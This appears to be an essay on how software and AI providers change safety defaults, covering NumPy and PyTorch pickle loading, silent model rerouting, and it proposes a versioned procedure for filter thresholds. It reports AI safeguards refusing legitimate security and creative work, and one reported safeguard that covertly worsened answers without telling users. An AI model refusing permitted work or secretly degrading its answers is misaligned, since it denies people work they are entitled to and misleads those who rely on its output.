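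In January 2019, the danger got an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. In the GitHub discussion *numpy load function with evil data will cause command execution*, several people objected that the function was working as documented, and one called the entry "largely bogus". Some participants still supported a safer default. The plan was to show a warning first, and one participant thought the change could be included in NumPy 1.17.

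Linux distributors that package NumPy reached different conclusions. SUSE (2019) changed the default on 18 February and warned customers that this "might break your application". Bonaccorso wrote in Debian's *Add notes for CVE-2019-6446/python-numpy* that changing a default in a stable release "is not sensible". Red Hat lowered its rating of the flaw from important to moderate. An attacker would need something like a web service that loaded files from strangers, and a brief search found no such use in the packages Red Hat supported.

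SUSE made its change in NumPy 1.8.0, and CentOS carries a patch that makes the same change in 1.14.3. Someone who had pinned version 1.14.3 could therefore get either default, depending on who supplied the copy. SUSE also promised to warn callers who had left the argument unset, but the code in openSUSE's *File CVE-2019-6446_numpy_load.patch of Package python-numpy.9678* creates a warning and never displays it.

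NumPy's developers changed a default in version 1.16.3, released in April 2019, so that loading pickled object arrays "now requires an explicit opt-in". The release notes call this the most noticeable change in the release. Waiting for 1.17 would have left out people on Python 2.7, because 1.16 was the last series to support it.

The new default broke programs that loaded their own harmless files. *Fix tf.keras.dataset.mnist/reuters np v1.16.3* (Tang, 2019) repaired two dataset loaders in the AI library TensorFlow by adding `allow_pickle=True`. In the forum thread *ValueError*, a student on a machine-learning course made the same repair to a text classifier. The setting's name appeared in the error message, so the cause was easy to find.

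### PyTorch's six months of warnings

PyTorch's `torch.load` function reads saved models, which people routinely download from strangers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that repositories with pickle models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face get over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Researchers have found models there that steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer.

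With the option `weights_only=True`, PyTorch runs only a short list of approved functions while it loads a file. Warnings began in version 2.4, released on 24 July 2024 (PyTorch, 2024), and the option became the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only* uses the placeholder technique, with `None` as the temporary default, so only calls that hadn't set `weights_only` triggered the warning. The warning explained the danger and the coming change but gave no date or version number. It also reached people who hadn't written the call, such as the user who started *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, who saw it whenever they installed Whisper because the call was in Whisper's code.

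To estimate how many models the new default would reject, Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and could examine 1,426 of them. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside the approved list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

A rejected model produces an error with instructions. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, users who trust the file can set `weights_only=False` or approve the specific function it needs. Those who can't edit the call can set an environment variable, a setting outside the program. One variable forces strict loading everywhere. Another restores the old behaviour only where the caller left the argument unset, so it can't override an explicit choice of strict loading.

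A safer default protects people only if the software they use doesn't override it. Kellas and colleagues found that the language-processing library flair turns strict loading off because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't approve. This exposes flair's users again, although they never chose the weaker setting. Strict loading also had a flaw before PyTorch 2.10.0 that let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code even with `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026).

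### Why the direction of the change matters

When NumPy and PyTorch each tightened a default, the affected programs stopped with an error. A loosened filter causes no error, so the deployer may learn of the change only if somebody complains about the content it lets through.

This difference is a reason to tighten quickly and loosen slowly, but even a visible failure has a cost. A provider could compare the two costs of a tightening like this:

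change at once if h × T > s × B

Here h is the harm per day under the old default, and T is the length of the warning period in days. B is the harm from the failures that an immediate change would cause, and s is the share of that harm a warning would prevent.

Suppose an old default lets through ten seriously harmful answers a day. A 90-day warning period would allow 900 such answers. If an immediate change would interrupt 200 products, and a warning would lead a quarter of their owners to prepare, waiting would prevent 50 interruptions. The provider has to judge whether 50 interruptions are worse than 900 harmful answers. With a week's notice, there would be only 70 harmful answers, but fewer owners would be ready. The share of owners who prepare could be small, since Kim found that most programs moved off retired models only after the shutdown.

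While a provider waits to loosen a default, the filter goes on blocking legitimate content, but a deployer who minds can usually set a looser threshold immediately. If the provider loosens the default without waiting, the deployers who lose protection are the ones who don't know they need to act. Waiting therefore does little harm if the setting is adjustable. The argument is weaker for refusals that come from a model's training, because a deployer can't simply reduce those with a setting.

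### Tightenings that users could not see

Tightening a safety default doesn't always produce an error. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Classifiers watched for suspicious cybersecurity work, and flagged requests could go to the older GPT-5.2 instead, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

A week after the release, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that the model had worked normally since the morning and then become slower and "very different". The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's model field. The requests had still returned answers, with no error. Some of these flags apparently came from a bug that OpenAI later fixed.

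OpenAI published the policy before it added notices to its products. The *Cyber Safety* page mentioned notices in a test version of the Codex command-line program and promised them elsewhere within days. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) says that by April, Codex showed a notice when it switched models, and developers had reported dozens of false alarms.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that a safeguard deliberately worsened answers to requests that seemed to involve developing language models, and that Anthropic didn't tell users when this happened. After complaints, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was a new model, so Anthropic wasn't tightening restrictions on one already in use, but the case shows that a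 provider can restrict a model without making it refuse requests.

A refusal can also go unnoticed if it arrives as ordinary text. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise 5,000 support tickets overnight, and a new safeguard makes it decline 100 of them. The program stores the 100 refusals as summaries and records no failures. A person reading a chat would see the problem at once, but it may be weeks before anyone reads those summaries.

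### Who pays for a sudden tightening?

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity protections for Claude. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a help page warned that the protections might flag some legitimate defensive work and offered a form for requesting an exemption. Security researchers complained that one suspicious passage earlier in a conversation could block a harmless follow-up, forcing them to start again. One called this "absolutely obnoxious". The researchers could see that Claude had blocked them, but they couldn't restore the old behaviour themselves.

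Another case may have occurred that summer. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes complaints that Google's Gemini app began refusing creative writing requests, and even a question about document formatting, after an update in late August. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86.

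The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from user reports, and nobody seems to have run the same prompts before and after the update. The article also cites a 9 August report that the filters missed explicit images, but that was before the update. In any case, this was a finished app, so its users had no threshold to adjust.

Security requests are hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or planning to break into it. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group explains that defenders often have to reproduce an attack to tell whether a suspected flaw is dangerous or whether a repair works. The article also reports that even verified professionals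 may have a request answered in full one day and refused another day.

Software developers can run into these limits too. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he worked on. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic says users don't need verification to patch known issues, so this may have been a false alarm. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to show identity documents, give up any special data-retention terms and wait several working days.

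A nurse treating an overdose may ask how much paracetamol is lethal, but so may someone about to take one. If a provider tightens a self-harm filter overnight, a hospital's reference tool could stop answering that question when staff need it.

NumPy users could turn pickle loading back on with one line of code, but the same solution wouldn't work for every AI safeguard. Someone who turns pickle loading back on mainly risks their own computer. Cybersecurity safeguards protect other people from the person making the request, and an attacker would use a one-line exemption too. Some identity check is therefore reasonable, but the provider then has to weigh several days of blocked work when deciding whether to change the default at once. It could reduce the delay by opening applications before the safeguard takes effect.

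### Four positions on changing defaults

Some people think providers should always ship the safest default, since many deployers will never change the setting. This works well if the stricter value rarely blocks anything useful. Otherwise people look for ways around it, as flair's developers did. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, believes that such restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards open models from China, according to InternetUA. techtipsy writes that criminals already use models without safeguards. These points weaken the case for a strict default less if the open models can't do the same work, because the safeguard then still denies attackers some capability.

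Deployers know their products, which is a good reason to let them override a safety default, but not a reason to change the default without telling them. The owner of a children's homework site, for example, knows more about its visitors than Google does. But a deployer who leaves a threshold unset may not know that there is a choice, and the provider's default then applies. The people harmed may be the site's visitors, who didn't choose the setting either.

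Others argue against advance notice because it helps attackers. This objection was weak for pickle because NumPy had documented the danger for years. It is stronger for a filter that is about to tighten, because people who know the date can generate what they want before then. In that case, the provider can tighten the filter first and explain the change the same day. The objection doesn't justify hiding a planned loosening, since attackers can't exploit it before it happens.

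If every program could keep an older version's defaults forever, some would still load pickle files from untrusted sources. Go limits how long it keeps old behaviour and makes exceptions for security. But the old default is sometimes the stricter one, and freezing it would have kept Gemini's filters on. A provider could keep the old default for existing deployers when the new one is looser, and still apply urgent tightenings at once.

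### A proposed procedure for a filter default

The following is a proposal, and no provider is known to do all of it. If a provider wants to turn off a harassment filter that currently blocks content rated medium or high, existing deployers should keep the filter until they choose otherwise.

**1. Return the settings that applied.** Each response lists the threshold, where it came from and which version of the filter produced the rating. A simplified response might include this:

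```json
{
  "model": "assistant-002",
  "api_version": "2026-12-01",
  "filter_version": "7",
  "harassment": {
    "threshold": "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE",
    "source": "default"
  },
  "notice": "In API version 2027-06-01, the default is OFF."
}
```

The deployer's program can save this information and raise an alarm if a value changes. OpenAI's responses already include some of it. The log in *Ask HN* showed a repetition penalty as well as the model's name, which is how the subscriber discovered the switch.

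The provider adds the notice to a response only if the request didn't set the threshold. It also emails the account's owner, since few people read every response. PyTorch and scikit-learn also limit their warnings to callers who didn't set the parameter whose default is changing.

A provider can also check whether the change would matter by comparing the filter's existing rating of each message with both thresholds and counting the differences, without storing the text. The provider could then report in the email that the old setting blocked 50 of the last 10,000 messages and the new one would block none. Go similarly counts how often an old setting affects a program. The provider still wouldn't know how the model would have answered the blocked messages, so a deployer who sees a high count should test some of them before switching.

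**3. The provider ties the new value to a declared API version.** A deployer gets the new default by changing the date in its requests to 2027-06-01. If a request contains no date, the provider uses the version that was current when the account made its first request, as Stripe does. Moving an alias to a new model doesn't change the filter's default, unlike in Google's case, where the default came with the model.

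The provider doesn't need to force existing accounts onto the looser value after a year or two, because an old threshold is only a stored setting, while keeping an old model running takes expensive computers. If the provider eventually withdraws the filter itself, requests that rely on it should fail with an error until the deployer confirms that it no longer wants the protection.

If people are using a weakness to cause serious harm, the provider can tighten the default for every API version immediately. It publishes a notice the same day, and blocked requests return an error code that identifies the change. If the risk falls mainly on the deployer, the error also explains how to restore the old value. If other people are at risk, the provider offers a quick review for verified professionals. The emergency default has an end date, when the provider must withdraw it or justify keeping it.

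A provider can loosen a safety default without a warning period only to undo a recent mistake. For instance, if a faulty filter update begins blocking messages to a crisis service, the provider should restore the previous filter at once, because deployers have already tested their products with it.

| Part of the proposal | What exists already | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in each response | OpenAI returns the model's name and some settings | Thresholds, their source and the filter's version |
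| Targeted warnings | PyTorch and scikit-learn warn callers who set nothing | Warnings from a hosted filter, with a count of affected messages |
| Defaults tied to a version | Go and Stripe do this for other kinds of settings | A safety threshold that stays the same when the model changes |
| Emergency route | NumPy and SUSE changed a default quickly for security | An end date, and a rule against sudden loosening |

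The procedure works less well if the provider also retrains the classifier, because the same threshold may then block different messages. The provider could run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a few weeks and report how many decisions differ. Refusals that the model learned in training have no stored threshold to preserve, so the closest substitute is to keep the old model snapshot available while deployers test the new one.
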